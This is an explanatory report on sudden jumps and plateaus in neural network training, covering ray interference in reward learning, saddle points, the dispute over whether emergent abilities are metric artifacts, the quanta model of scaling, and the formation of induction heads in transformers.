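# Phase transitions in neural network training and the ray-interference hypothesis

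## Learning curves, plateaus and how networks are trained

Neural networks usually improve gradually during training, but on some tasks a network makes almost no measurable progress for a long stretch and then acquires an ability within a small share of the training run. Researchers call the flat stretch a plateau and often call the change that ends it a phase transition, by analogy with physics, where a small drop in temperature can turn water into ice. More than one mechanism can produce this pattern. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes one that arises in systems that learn by trial and reward, when parts of a task compete inside one network and a part the system still does badly gives it little to learn from.

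Gopalani and Hu (2025) describe a small experiment with a plateau in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*. They gave a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, lists of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 16. The network had to answer each list with another 16 numbers. The first was a copy of the first number on the list. Each later one was the sum of the number in the same position on the list and the number before it on the list, minus 17 if the sum was 17 or more. For a list that begins 5, 14, 9, the correct answer begins 5, 2, 6. Between steps 50 and 150 of training, the network's error barely fell. Then it dropped steeply, and the share of correct answers rose just as fast. The error at step 140 gave little reason to expect this, although some quantities inside the network had been changing throughout the plateau.

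### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means finding good values for them. The network in the moving-sum experiment was about as small as a transformer can be. Gopalani and Hu also examined versions of Pythia, an openly published family of language models, with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

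A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and single numbers in the moving-sum task. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the actual next token. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for one token is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. A loss curve plots the average loss against the number of training steps.

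The best possible loss can be above zero. In the moving-sum experiment, the network had to predict the numbers on the list as well as the answers. The list is random, so no method can give its numbers a probability better than 1 in 16 on average. Each number therefore has a loss of about 2.8 whatever the network has learned, and the curve levels off well above zero even when every answer is right.

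Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct when the network always outputs its most probable token. It is a coarser measure than loss. If the probability of the correct token rises from 0.01 to 0.2, the loss on that token falls by about 3, but accuracy does not change as long as some wrong token is still more probable.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list with one entry for each parameter, and each entry gives the change in loss per small increase in that parameter. A training step moves every parameter a little way in the direction that reduces the loss:

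new θ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The rule uses only the local slope, so where the loss is nearly flat, the parameters hardly move, even if the loss would be much lower a short distance away. In practice the computer estimates the gradient from a batch of examples. Gopalani and Hu used batches of 256 lists and Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step separately for each parameter.

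During a training run, researchers save copies of all the network's parameters at intervals. These copies, called checkpoints, let them test what the network could do at an earlier step, or restart training from that step with something altered. Comparing checkpoints also lets researchers date a change and narrow down which components caused it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks. They can date a change only to the interval between two checkpoints. For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, another open language model, the earliest checkpoint available to Gopalani and Hu came from step 150 and the next from step 600. If a change began and ended between those steps, researchers could see from the checkpoints that it had happened, but not whether it had been sudden.

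### Fresh data and repeated data

A network can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorizing the answers instead of learning the rule behind them. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training to use as a test set, and they plot one curve for the training data and another for the test data.

How much training loss and test loss can differ depends on where the training examples come from. Gopalani and Hu drew 256 new lists at every step from 16¹⁶ possible lists, or about 18 billion billion, so the network almost never trained on the same list twice. Every batch was in effect a test, and training loss matched test loss. When the loss on fresh data plateaus and then falls, the network has moved from not having the solution to having it. This pattern is called abrupt learning.

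The other arrangement is to train repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, with each complete pass called an epoch. Because the examples repeat, the network can improve its training accuracy by memorizing them. Training accuracy can reach 100 per cent while test accuracy stays near the level of guessing. In some experiments, test accuracy rises only much later, a phenomenon called grokking. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) treats grokking as a separation in time between early fitting and late generalization.

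Grokking and abrupt learning can look alike on a plot of test accuracy, with a long flat line and then a jump. But a network that is about to grok already has a low training loss, so the question is why one solution gives way to another that fits the training data no better. In abrupt learning, the network does not do well on the training data before the jump. Barez and colleagues also warn that the pretraining of language models, the long first phase in which they learn to predict text, differs from the usual grokking experiment in the size of the data set and the number of epochs, and that nobody has yet shown that the numerical results carry over.

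### Attention

To compute a moving sum, the network has to combine numbers from different positions in the sequence. A transformer does this with attention. For each position, the network computes a vector called a query, along with a key and a value for every position it may draw on. It then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys better match the query, and passes the sum to the position the query came from. One such set of queries, keys and values makes up an attention head. Large models run many heads in parallel in each of many layers, and process each position separately between attention steps.

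The table of weights is called the attention map. The best map for the moving sum is simple. For example, the seventh answer should draw only on the sixth and seventh numbers in the list. The network doesn't start with this map, so gradient descent has to find it, along with a way to add the two numbers.

### Learning from answers and learning from attempts

The moving-sum network learned from correct answers, which is called supervised learning. Language model pretraining works the same way, with the actual next token of a text as the answer. In reinforcement learning, the system, usually called an agent, tries an action and receives a reward that depends on how well it did, but it isn't told the correct answer. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the agent learns from actions that its current policy chose.

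In a simple example, a network makes a single choice between a left and a right button, and only the right one earns a reward of 1. The network has one adjustable score, which determines the probability u that it presses right. As the score increases, u rises along the usual S-shaped curve between 0 and 1.

In supervised training, a teacher tells the learner at every step that "right" is correct. Gradient descent on −log u then raises the score at a rate of 1 − u, so the learner improves fastest when it is nearly always wrong and slows down as it becomes more accurate.

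An on-policy learner must press the right-hand button to discover that it gives a reward. When it does, it receives the same update as before, 1 − u. When it presses the left-hand button, it earns nothing, and the simplest method makes no update. Since it presses the right-hand button only with probability u, its average learning speed is u(1 − u). Schaul and colleagues derive both formulas for their own example. The extra factor u makes learning depend on present performance. Subtracting a fixed amount from every reward, so that a left-hand press counts against that button, makes individual updates less erratic but leaves the average speed at u(1 − u).

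The supervised learner is only twice as fast at u = 0.5 but a hundred times as fast at u = 0.01. Assuming very small steps, and in units where the learning rate is 1, the supervised learner takes about 5.6 units to get from u = 0.01 to u = 0.5, and the on-policy learner takes about 108. Starting from u = 0.001, they take about 7.9 and 1,013. The tenfold worse start adds only about 2.3 units to the supervised learner's time but makes the on-policy learner's time nearly ten times longer. The on-policy learner's reward stays close to zero for most of that time and then climbs quickly, because each success makes the next one more likely.

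The same difference appears in a task with real images. In *Delightful Policy Gradient*, Osband (2026) trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, once with the correct labels and once with only a reward for each correct guess. The error fell faster with labels. Part of the gap came from the noise in single guesses, but some of it remained when Osband reduced that noise by drawing many guesses for each image. The average update from rewards weights each image by the network's current chance of getting it right, so an image it recognizes 99 per cent of the time counts for more than one it recognizes half the time. Training on labels weights all images equally.

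A third option can make matters worse. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, consider a choice among rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, with starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Each option's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. At the start, the second-best option's score therefore rises more than four times as fast as the best one's, because the agent tries it more often. The agent drifted towards an inferior option and took over 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

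On-policy learning can't explain plateaus in general, because the moving-sum network was given the correct answer at every step and its learning curve still plateaued.

### Saddle points

A flat stretch in the loss can mean that the network is near a minimum or near a saddle point. The slope is zero at both points, but the loss can still fall from a saddle point. For example, the surface whose height is x² − y² has a saddle point at the origin. It curves upwards along the x direction and downwards along the y direction, like a riding saddle. Gradient descent placed exactly at the origin would never move, because the slope there is zero in every direction, even though any movement along y leads down.

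The slope is 2x in the x direction and −2y in the y direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2. Suppose descent starts at x = 1 and y = 0.001, almost exactly on the line that leads into the saddle point.

| Step | x | y | Height x² − y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.038 | −0.001 |
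| 30 | 0.001 | 0.237 | −0.056 |
| 38 | 0.0002 | 1.021 | −1.04 |

The height falls by almost 1 in the first ten steps and by little more than 0.01 in the next ten. Then the descent speeds up, and the height drops by about 1 again in the last eight steps. Judging by the height alone, the run would seem to be over at step 20, but y grows by 20 per cent at every step, even when the height hardly changes. The plateau is longer when y starts closer to zero. Dividing the initial y by ten adds about 13 steps, and if y starts at exactly zero, the plateau never ends.

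A real network has millions of directions instead of two, and its loss cannot fall forever, but the same thing can happen near a saddle point of its loss. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which gradient descent passes near a series of saddle points and learns a more complex solution after each one. Mathematicians have worked out this theory mainly for simplified networks. The reward learner above has a similar flat region, because its gradient is close to zero when its chance of success is, even though it could still gain nearly all of the possible reward. Schaul and colleagues build on this connection. Their formal definition of a plateau requires learning to slow down before it speeds up again.

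### Steps, data and model size

Reports that an ability "suddenly appeared" can refer to different experiments, depending on what the plot's horizontal axis shows. Zhao makes this part of the definition, arguing that a curve of ability means little unless the researcher states which quantity varies, which questions were used and how the answers were scored.

If the horizontal axis shows training steps, the curve follows one network through one run, and a jump means that the network changed within a short time. If the axis shows model size, each point is a different network, usually measured after training. When a network with 10 billion parameters can do multiplication and one with 1 billion cannot, the larger one may have learned it gradually over its whole run, with no plateau. The axis can also show the amount of data, to compare networks trained on smaller and larger collections.

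Training on fresh data increases the number of steps and the amount of data together, so their effects are easy to confuse. By step 150, the moving-sum network had also seen 38,400 lists, and the curve alone does not show which of the two mattered. An experimenter can separate them by fixing the data set and continuing to train, as in the experiments that produce grokking. This report is about phase transitions that occur as the number of training steps increases.

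Even along that axis, a sudden change can be hard to see. Barez and colleagues point out that a language model's total loss usually declines smoothly, while its performance on a single task may jump. One explanation is that the total loss averages over many abilities. If each ability arrives abruptly but at a different time, and accounts for only a small part of the loss, the drops merge into a gradual decline. The moving-sum network was trained on only one kind of problem, so little else in its loss could obscure the drop.

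## How to tell a real jump from an effect of measurement

### What a phase transition is in physics

A phase is a state of matter, such as ice, liquid water or steam. A phase transition is a change from one phase to another as an outside condition, usually temperature, varies. Physicists track the change with an order parameter, a single number that summarizes the state of the system and changes sharply at the transition. Density can serve as the order parameter for boiling water, while the usual choice for a magnet is magnetization, which measures how closely the atoms' magnetic directions align.

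In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps from one value to another. When water boils at 100 °C, it turns into steam about 1,600 times less dense, with no stable state in between. In a second-order transition, the order parameter changes continuously, but its slope changes abruptly. As iron heats up, its magnetization shrinks faster and faster until it reaches zero at about 770 °C, then stays at zero above that temperature.

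Strictly speaking, such breaks occur only in an infinitely large system. The average properties of a finite number of atoms vary smoothly with temperature, and the curve gets steeper as the number of atoms grows. A glass of water holds more than 10²⁴ molecules, so the difference is too small to notice.

Only part of this applies to a training run. An order parameter is easy to find. For the moving-sum network, it could be the probability of the correct answer or the share of attention on the right two numbers. But the number of training steps is a poor stand-in for temperature. A physicist sets a temperature, waits for the system to settle and then measures it, whereas a network on a plateau has not settled. A closer comparison is water cooled below its freezing point, which can stay liquid for a long time and then freeze within seconds. Training also moves the parameters a little at a time,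 so a quantity that depends smoothly on them, such as the loss, never has a true gap. A jump in training can only mean a change that takes a small share of the run.

Letting the starting success rate approach zero is a partial counterpart to the large-system limit in physics. The on-policy learner with two buttons, starting from a success rate of 0.01, needs about 95 units of time to reach 0.1 and then about 27 to climb from 0.1 to 0.9. If it starts from 0.001, it needs about 1,000 units to reach 0.1, but the climb still takes about 27. The climb takes up 22 per cent of the total time in the first case and under 3 per cent in the second. As the starting rate approaches zero, the learning curve approaches a vertical step when plotted against the fraction of the time taken to reach 0.9. Theorists take limits of this kind in simplified models of attention, where they can distinguish first-order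 from second-order transitions, but "phase transition" remains an analogy when applied to a single network of fixed size.

Many researchers use the term "phase transition" even more loosely. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) applies it to any dramatic change in behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems.

### A score, a loss and a mechanism

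Someone who reports a jump may mean that a score rose suddenly, that the loss fell suddenly, or that the network began to compute its answers in a different way. These claims need different evidence, because any one of them can be true without the others.

A score can jump while the network hardly changes. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the network's probability for the right one rises from 0.48 to 0.52. The network's answer changes from wrong to right, although its loss on the question falls only from 0.73 to 0.65. If this probability passes 0.5 on many questions at the same time, accuracy rises sharply.

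A sudden fall in the loss is better evidence, but lowering the learning rate partway through a run can also cause one. The parameters then fluctuate less and the loss often drops at once, though the network may have learned no new method. The mechanism can also change while the training loss stays almost level, as in grokking, where one solution replaces another that fits the training data equally well. To show a change of mechanism, researchers have to look inside the network, for example by comparing attention maps or switching off a component at checkpoints before and after the supposed jump.

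### The argument that the metric makes the jump

Most of the dispute over measurement concerns model size rather than training steps. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of cases. In most of them, the prompt included a few worked examples of the task, and the model received no further training. On a test of short sums and multiplications, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, but Google's PaLM beat chance at 540 billion.

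The model size at which an ability appears can differ between model families. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests for language models, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation for the sharp curves. Their argument runs as follows:

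1. As models in a family grow, their average loss per token falls smoothly. Studies of many model families support this, and often find that the loss follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by the same factor.
2. The probability of producing a correct token is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
3. Many tests give credit only when every token of an answer is correct. If each of L tokens is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is correct with probability p^L.
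4. Other tests are multiple-choice and give full credit when the right option is the most probable one, and otherwise none.
5. Small test sets cannot register very low success rates, so small models appear to have no ability at all. Researchers also test only a few large models, which leaves gaps in the steep part of the curve.

A smooth improvement in the model can produce a sharp rise in the score. The effect is strong when, for example, the answer is 20 tokens long.

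| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens, on average | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 1 per cent |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 | 12 per cent |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 36 per cent |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 67 per cent |

The loss falls by a little more than half from each row to the next, which is roughly what a power law would give for models whose sizes grow by a constant factor. The number of wrong tokens falls just as steadily, but the last column starts near zero and then climbs steeply. Smaller models would extend the flat part, since a model with a 0.65 chance of getting each token right gives a fully correct answer only about once in 5,500 attempts. Even at 0.80, a model would more often than not get no fully correct answers on a test of 50 questions.

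Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having the four GPT-3 models then publicly available multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the whole answer had to be right, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

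Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at which metrics had produced the published claims. On BIG-Bench, two metrics, exact match with the correct answer and the multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had listed by hand. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench's tasks use each metric. A direct comparison gives stronger evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues took the tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and scored them with the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. For a two-way question, the Brier score is the squared gap between the outcome and the probability the model gave it.

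Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps of their own by training small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. This proves that a metric can create a jump from smooth progress, but not that every reported jump arose in this way, and they state that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further when he spoke to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, attributing the appearance of emergence to the choice of metric alone.

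### Where the argument stops

Wei and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that exact matching can make small improvements look like emergence. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks that appeared to jump, and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were close to chance. But they thought the metric was only part of the explanation, because it does not explain why the quality of a solution's intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance, and because jumps also appear in classification, where the answer is a single choice. The Brier scores partly address the objection about classification.

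The premise that tokens are independent is weaker. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that it is false and use it as an approximation. Errors tend to cluster, since a network that approaches a problem the wrong way will get most of the answer wrong. If every answer were either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance of a perfect answer would equal the average accuracy per token, and exact matching would add no sharpness. The formula p^L therefore overstates how much sharpness exact matching adds when errors cluster.

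The most important premise is that the loss falls smoothly. Scaling laws describe the average loss over large amounts of varied text, but the loss on a single task may not follow the same curve, so researchers have to check the premise for each task. It fails over training steps in the moving-sum experiment, where the loss stayed level and then dropped steeply. The choice of metric cannot explain that drop, because cross-entropy already reflects small improvements in probability.

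A smooth score also doesn't show how the network is adding. The network can earn partial credit on a sum by crude methods, such as estimating the leading digit from the size of the numbers or adding only the last digits. A steady fall in edit distance could therefore reflect a series of different methods, each replacing or adding to the one before. Exact matching is sometimes the right measure, because an accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit. A sharp rise in exact matches can therefore matter a great deal in practice and still be poor evidence of a change inside the network. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists had similar reservations and thought the metric argument did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

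A jump in performance between model sizes doesn't mean that performance also jumps during training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) followed BIG-Bench tasks on which performance jumps from one model size to the next. It reports that within a single training run, the models learned these tasks gradually, although the scores varied a great deal between steps.

### How an average can hide jumps

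Measurement can also mislead in the other direction, by making many jumps look like a smooth curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expresses this idea mathematically, starting from three assumptions. A network learns separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most useful quanta first. The frequencies with which prediction requires these quanta follow a power law.

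Number the skills from the most to the least common. The share of tokens that need skill k is then

pₖ = Z / k^(α+1)

where α is a positive number and Z is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. To keep the sum simple, suppose that each token needs exactly one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a. When the network has learned the first n skills, every token that needs a later skill still has a loss of b. The average loss is

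Lₙ = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

For large n, an integral gives a close estimate of the sum in brackets, and the result is

Lₙ ≈ a + (b − a)(Z/α) / n^α

So the part of the loss that training can still remove shrinks as a power of the number of skills learned. With α = 1, Z is about 0.61. The most common skill is then needed for 61 per cent of tokens, the tenth for 0.6 per cent and the hundredth for 0.006 per cent. After the network has learned ten skills, about 6 per cent of the removable loss remains, and after a hundred, about 0.6 per cent. When it learns the hundredth skill, the loss on the tokens that need that skill falls from b to a. The average loss falls by 0.006 per cent of that amount, which no ordinary plot would show.

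To turn this into a learning curve, Michaud and colleagues assume that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. If the first skill takes T steps, the network learns skill n after T × n^(α+1) steps. After S steps, it has learned about (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) skills, and the removable loss is proportional to S^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 1, it learns the tenth skill after 100T steps and the hundredth after 10,000T, and the removable loss halves whenever the number of steps quadruples. Similarly, if every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters has room for a number of skills proportional to N, and its removable loss is proportional to N^(−α).

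Michaud and colleagues built a task that meets these assumptions. It combined 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Each input was a string of zeros and ones, part of which identified the puzzle. To solve a puzzle, the network had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even, and the positions differed from puzzle to puzzle. In a single training run, the loss on each puzzle stayed on a plateau and then dropped abruptly, generally earlier for more frequent puzzles. The average loss over all 500 puzzles fell smoothly, even though it combined hundreds of these abrupt drops.

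### How well the quanta model fits language models

The puzzles show that an average can be smooth even when its parts change suddenly. They are weak evidence that this happens with ordinary text, because the experimenters built the separate skills into the data, and an average of gradual changes would also look smooth.

Michaud and colleagues therefore examined the loss on about 10 million individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss fell at one particular size, but on most it fell at several, and on some it declined very smoothly. Their theory can fit this if most tokens depend on several skills, each of which lowers the loss a little. But with enough skills per token it could fit almost any smooth curve, so the smooth tokens do little to test it. They concede that a gradual process may be the simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is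 probably that everything a network learns is discrete. The sharp drops are uncertain evidence too, because each size was trained only once and chance differences between runs could have produced them.

They also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients, reasoning that tokens that rely on the same mechanism should affect the same parameters during training. Many groups made sense, such as one of tokens that continued a numerical sequence. Scaling across model sizes gave α ≈ 0.083, which under their theory implies a slope of about −1.08 on a log-log plot of group size against rank. The measured slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the prediction but also with quite different exponents.

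Later work supports some of the assumptions and weakens the case for others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a mathematical model of the data, so the frequencies need not be assumed. In the same model, however, networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel rather than strictly one after another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. This casts doubt on the model's learning times, the part most relevant to jumps within a run. Michaud and colleagues themselves doubt that skills are independent, since learning some may require learning others first.

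### Searching a smooth curve for jumps

Researchers can look for jumps hidden in a real training curve by dividing the data by the skills they expect to find, but this works only for skills they think of in advance. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) instead used an algorithm to group the tokens by how their losses changed during training.

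They first trained a transformer of 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, recording its loss on each of 5,000 output digits every 20 steps. Grouping digits with similar loss curves separated the positions in the answer, such as thousands from units, because the network learned them at different times. The grouping did not isolate the digits that depended on a 1 carried from the column to the right. In the best group, only 51 per cent of digits involved a carry, about what random sums would give.

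A single digit may depend on several skills, and its loss curve adds their effects together. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore split each change in loss by direction in the space of parameters. For a small move, the change in loss is approximately

change in loss ≈ Σ (slope along direction i) × (distance moved along direction i)

The researchers corrected for curvature and used the 50 directions in which the loss curved most strongly at various points in training. Adding up one direction's contributions over time gives a separate curve for each digit. Grouping the digits by these curves separated out those that involved carrying, which made up 97 per cent of the best group. The average loss levelled off after about 1,000 steps, but 36 per cent of the groups found with the new method had their breakthrough later, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves.

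The carrying result is good evidence that the overall loss had hidden a distinct piece of learning, but the 36 per cent figure is weaker evidence of sudden learning. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when the curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a moment. They also discarded directions and digits whose contribution to the loss rose over training, which favours curves that look like learning. Finally, a sharp fall in loss along one direction may not make the network suddenly better at anything, because movement along other directions can cancel it.

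They repeated the analysis on a 40-million-parameter model trained to predict Wikipedia text. Some groups matched points of grammar, such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along one direction, when the loss fell for a group of noun phrases that rename the noun before them, it rose for a group of similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, and vice versa. Movement that helps one part of the data and harms another is called interference in this field. Both models were tiny by current standards, and the method needs many closely spaced checkpoints, so nobody knows yet whether large language models would show the same pattern.

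### Averages over training runs

Averaging over runs can also hide jumps. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that sets the initial parameters and usually the order of the data, so different runs may jump at different steps. Suppose ten runs each jump from 0 to 100 per cent accuracy, the first at step 1,000, the second at step 2,000 and so on up to step 10,000. The average accuracy climbs by ten points every thousand steps, even though none of the ten networks improved steadily.

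Seeds can also determine whether a network acquires an ability at all. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even where continuous metrics smooth out some jumps, results from different seeds can still fall into two separate clusters. If 10 per cent of small networks, 50 per cent of medium-sized ones and 90 per cent of large ones learn a task perfectly, while the rest learn nothing, the average score rises gradually with size. A researcher who trains one network of each size will most likely see a jump. That jump reflects a real split between success and failure, but the size at which it appears depends partly on luck and is not a precise threshold.

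Only the learning curves of individual runs can show whether a network learned suddenly. Two clusters of final scores are not enough, because the successful networks might have improved gradually from the start while the others did not improve.

### Checks for a claimed jump

A researcher who wants to establish a phase transition in training can rule out most of the alternatives with a few checks:

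1. Redraw the curve with a linear horizontal axis. A change that lasts from step 10,000 to step 50,000 takes up 40 per cent of a run of 100,000 steps. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, it fills only 14 per cent of the width and looks much steeper.
2. Score the same outputs with a continuous measure, preferably the loss on the correct answers. If that improves steadily through the supposed jump, only the score has jumped.
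3. Use enough test questions. A network that gets none of 50 questions right could still have a true success rate of nearly 6 per cent. With 3,000 questions, the same result would put the rate below about 0.1 per cent.
4. Save several checkpoints within the jump itself, to measure how long it lasts.
5. Train with several seeds and plot every run separately. To average them, first line the runs up by the step at which each one jumps.
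6. Look for an outside cause, such as a change in the learning rate or the data at that step. If moving the change to a later step also moves the jump, the network's own learning is probably not the cause.
7. Where the curve is smooth, split the loss by type of example before concluding that nothing sudden happened.
8. For a claim about mechanism, disable the suspected component at checkpoints on both sides of the jump. If this does no harm before the jump and destroys the ability afterwards, the network has come to depend on that component in between.
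9. To test the analogy with physics, repeat the experiment with larger networks or harder versions of the task. If the transition takes up a steadily smaller share of the run, it behaves like a phase transition in a growing system. If the share stays the same, "rapid improvement" is the more accurate description.

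## Abilities that language models and game-playing networks acquired suddenly

Researchers have followed a few abilities through training closely enough to compare a network's performance with the changes inside it. The best-studied is the ability of language models to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Similar studies examine how networks learn English grammar, facts about individual people and chess concepts.

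### How an induction head works

A language model usually predicts the 500th token of a text better than the 50th, because it has more preceding text to use. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls this improvement in-context learning. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the "learning" consists only of using information in the text. Many researchers use the term more narrowly, for learning a task from a few worked examples.

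Some of this improvement comes from induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text begins "Ada Byron wrote that Ada" and each word is one token, an induction head makes "Byron" more likely to come next. It would do the same with two nonsense words, because it relies on the order of the words in this text rather than on which words tend to go together in the training data.

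The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each word to the next position, so the position of "Byron" also records that "Ada" came just before it. In the later layer, the induction head computes a query from the current word, "Ada", and compares it with keys that depend on the copied information.

| Position | Word | Copied from the position before | Matches the query "Ada"? |
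|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | nothing | no |
| 2 | Byron | Ada | yes |
| 3 | wrote | Byron | no |
| 4 | that | wrote | no |
| 5 | Ada | that | no |

The induction head therefore puts most of its attention on position 2 and passes on the word there, which raises the probability of "Byron". Without the copied information, it could only compare "Ada" with the words themselves, and it would find the first "Ada", which contains no information about the word that followed. This is why a standard single-layer transformer cannot form an induction head.

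Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different version in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In this version, the earlier head passes on the position of the previous "Ada", and the later head attends to the next position.

### The bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic analysed checkpoints of 34 transformers. The smallest had one layer, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they gave each model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again, and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy.

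The measure of in-context learning was the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference stayed below 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens, then stayed roughly constant. A difference of 0.4 means that the correct 500th token typically receives about 1.5 times the probability of the correct 50th token, compared with less than 1.2 times at 0.15. Induction heads formed in these models between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never gained much from the longer context.

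The total loss curve also has a visible bump in this window. Loss curves normally get steadily flatter, but this one became steeper for a while. A bump large enough to see in the total loss suggests that predictions changed for many kinds of token.

The losses on individual words also changed as one would expect from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions for the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book before and after the change. The models became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already occurred several times. They became worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

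In this case, the in-context learning score, the loss and the mechanism all changed together. The score is a difference between two losses, so the jump cannot be an artifact of an all-or-nothing metric.

How sudden the transition was depends on the model. In the large models, it came 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training. But Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each of these models, with the step number doubling from one to the next, so only about one checkpoint fell within the transition. The small models had 200 checkpoints each, which show the change in much more detail. They trained on only about 10 billion tokens, and their transition lasted from roughly 1 billion to 3 billion, a fifth of the run, which is long for a change described as sudden.

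The training schedule could also have contributed. In the small models, the learning rate increased over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the transition. The schedule cannot be the whole explanation, because the one-layer models followed it too and had no bump.

### Do induction heads cause the improvement?

Two changes that happen at the same time may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. They let each attention head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

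new key = s × (key of this token) + (1 − s) × (key of the previous token)

The network learned a separate value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change, a head no longer needs an earlier layer to identify the preceding token. If induction heads cause the improvement, one-layer models should now show it, and deeper models might show it sooner. One-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before.

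The researchers also disabled attention heads one at a time in trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. In standard transformers, attention also interacts with the layers that process each position separately, so disabling a head has side effects that make its own contribution harder to measure.

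Olsson and colleagues rate their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, standard | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlation and mechanism |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlation |

The researchers did not disable heads in the large models. An alternative explanation is that these models learn at this point to combine heads from different layers in many ways, and that induction heads are only one result. The steady score after the transition doesn't settle the question either. As a model improves at predicting the 50th token, it becomes harder to predict the 500th better by the same margin, so other mechanisms may later account for part of the score.

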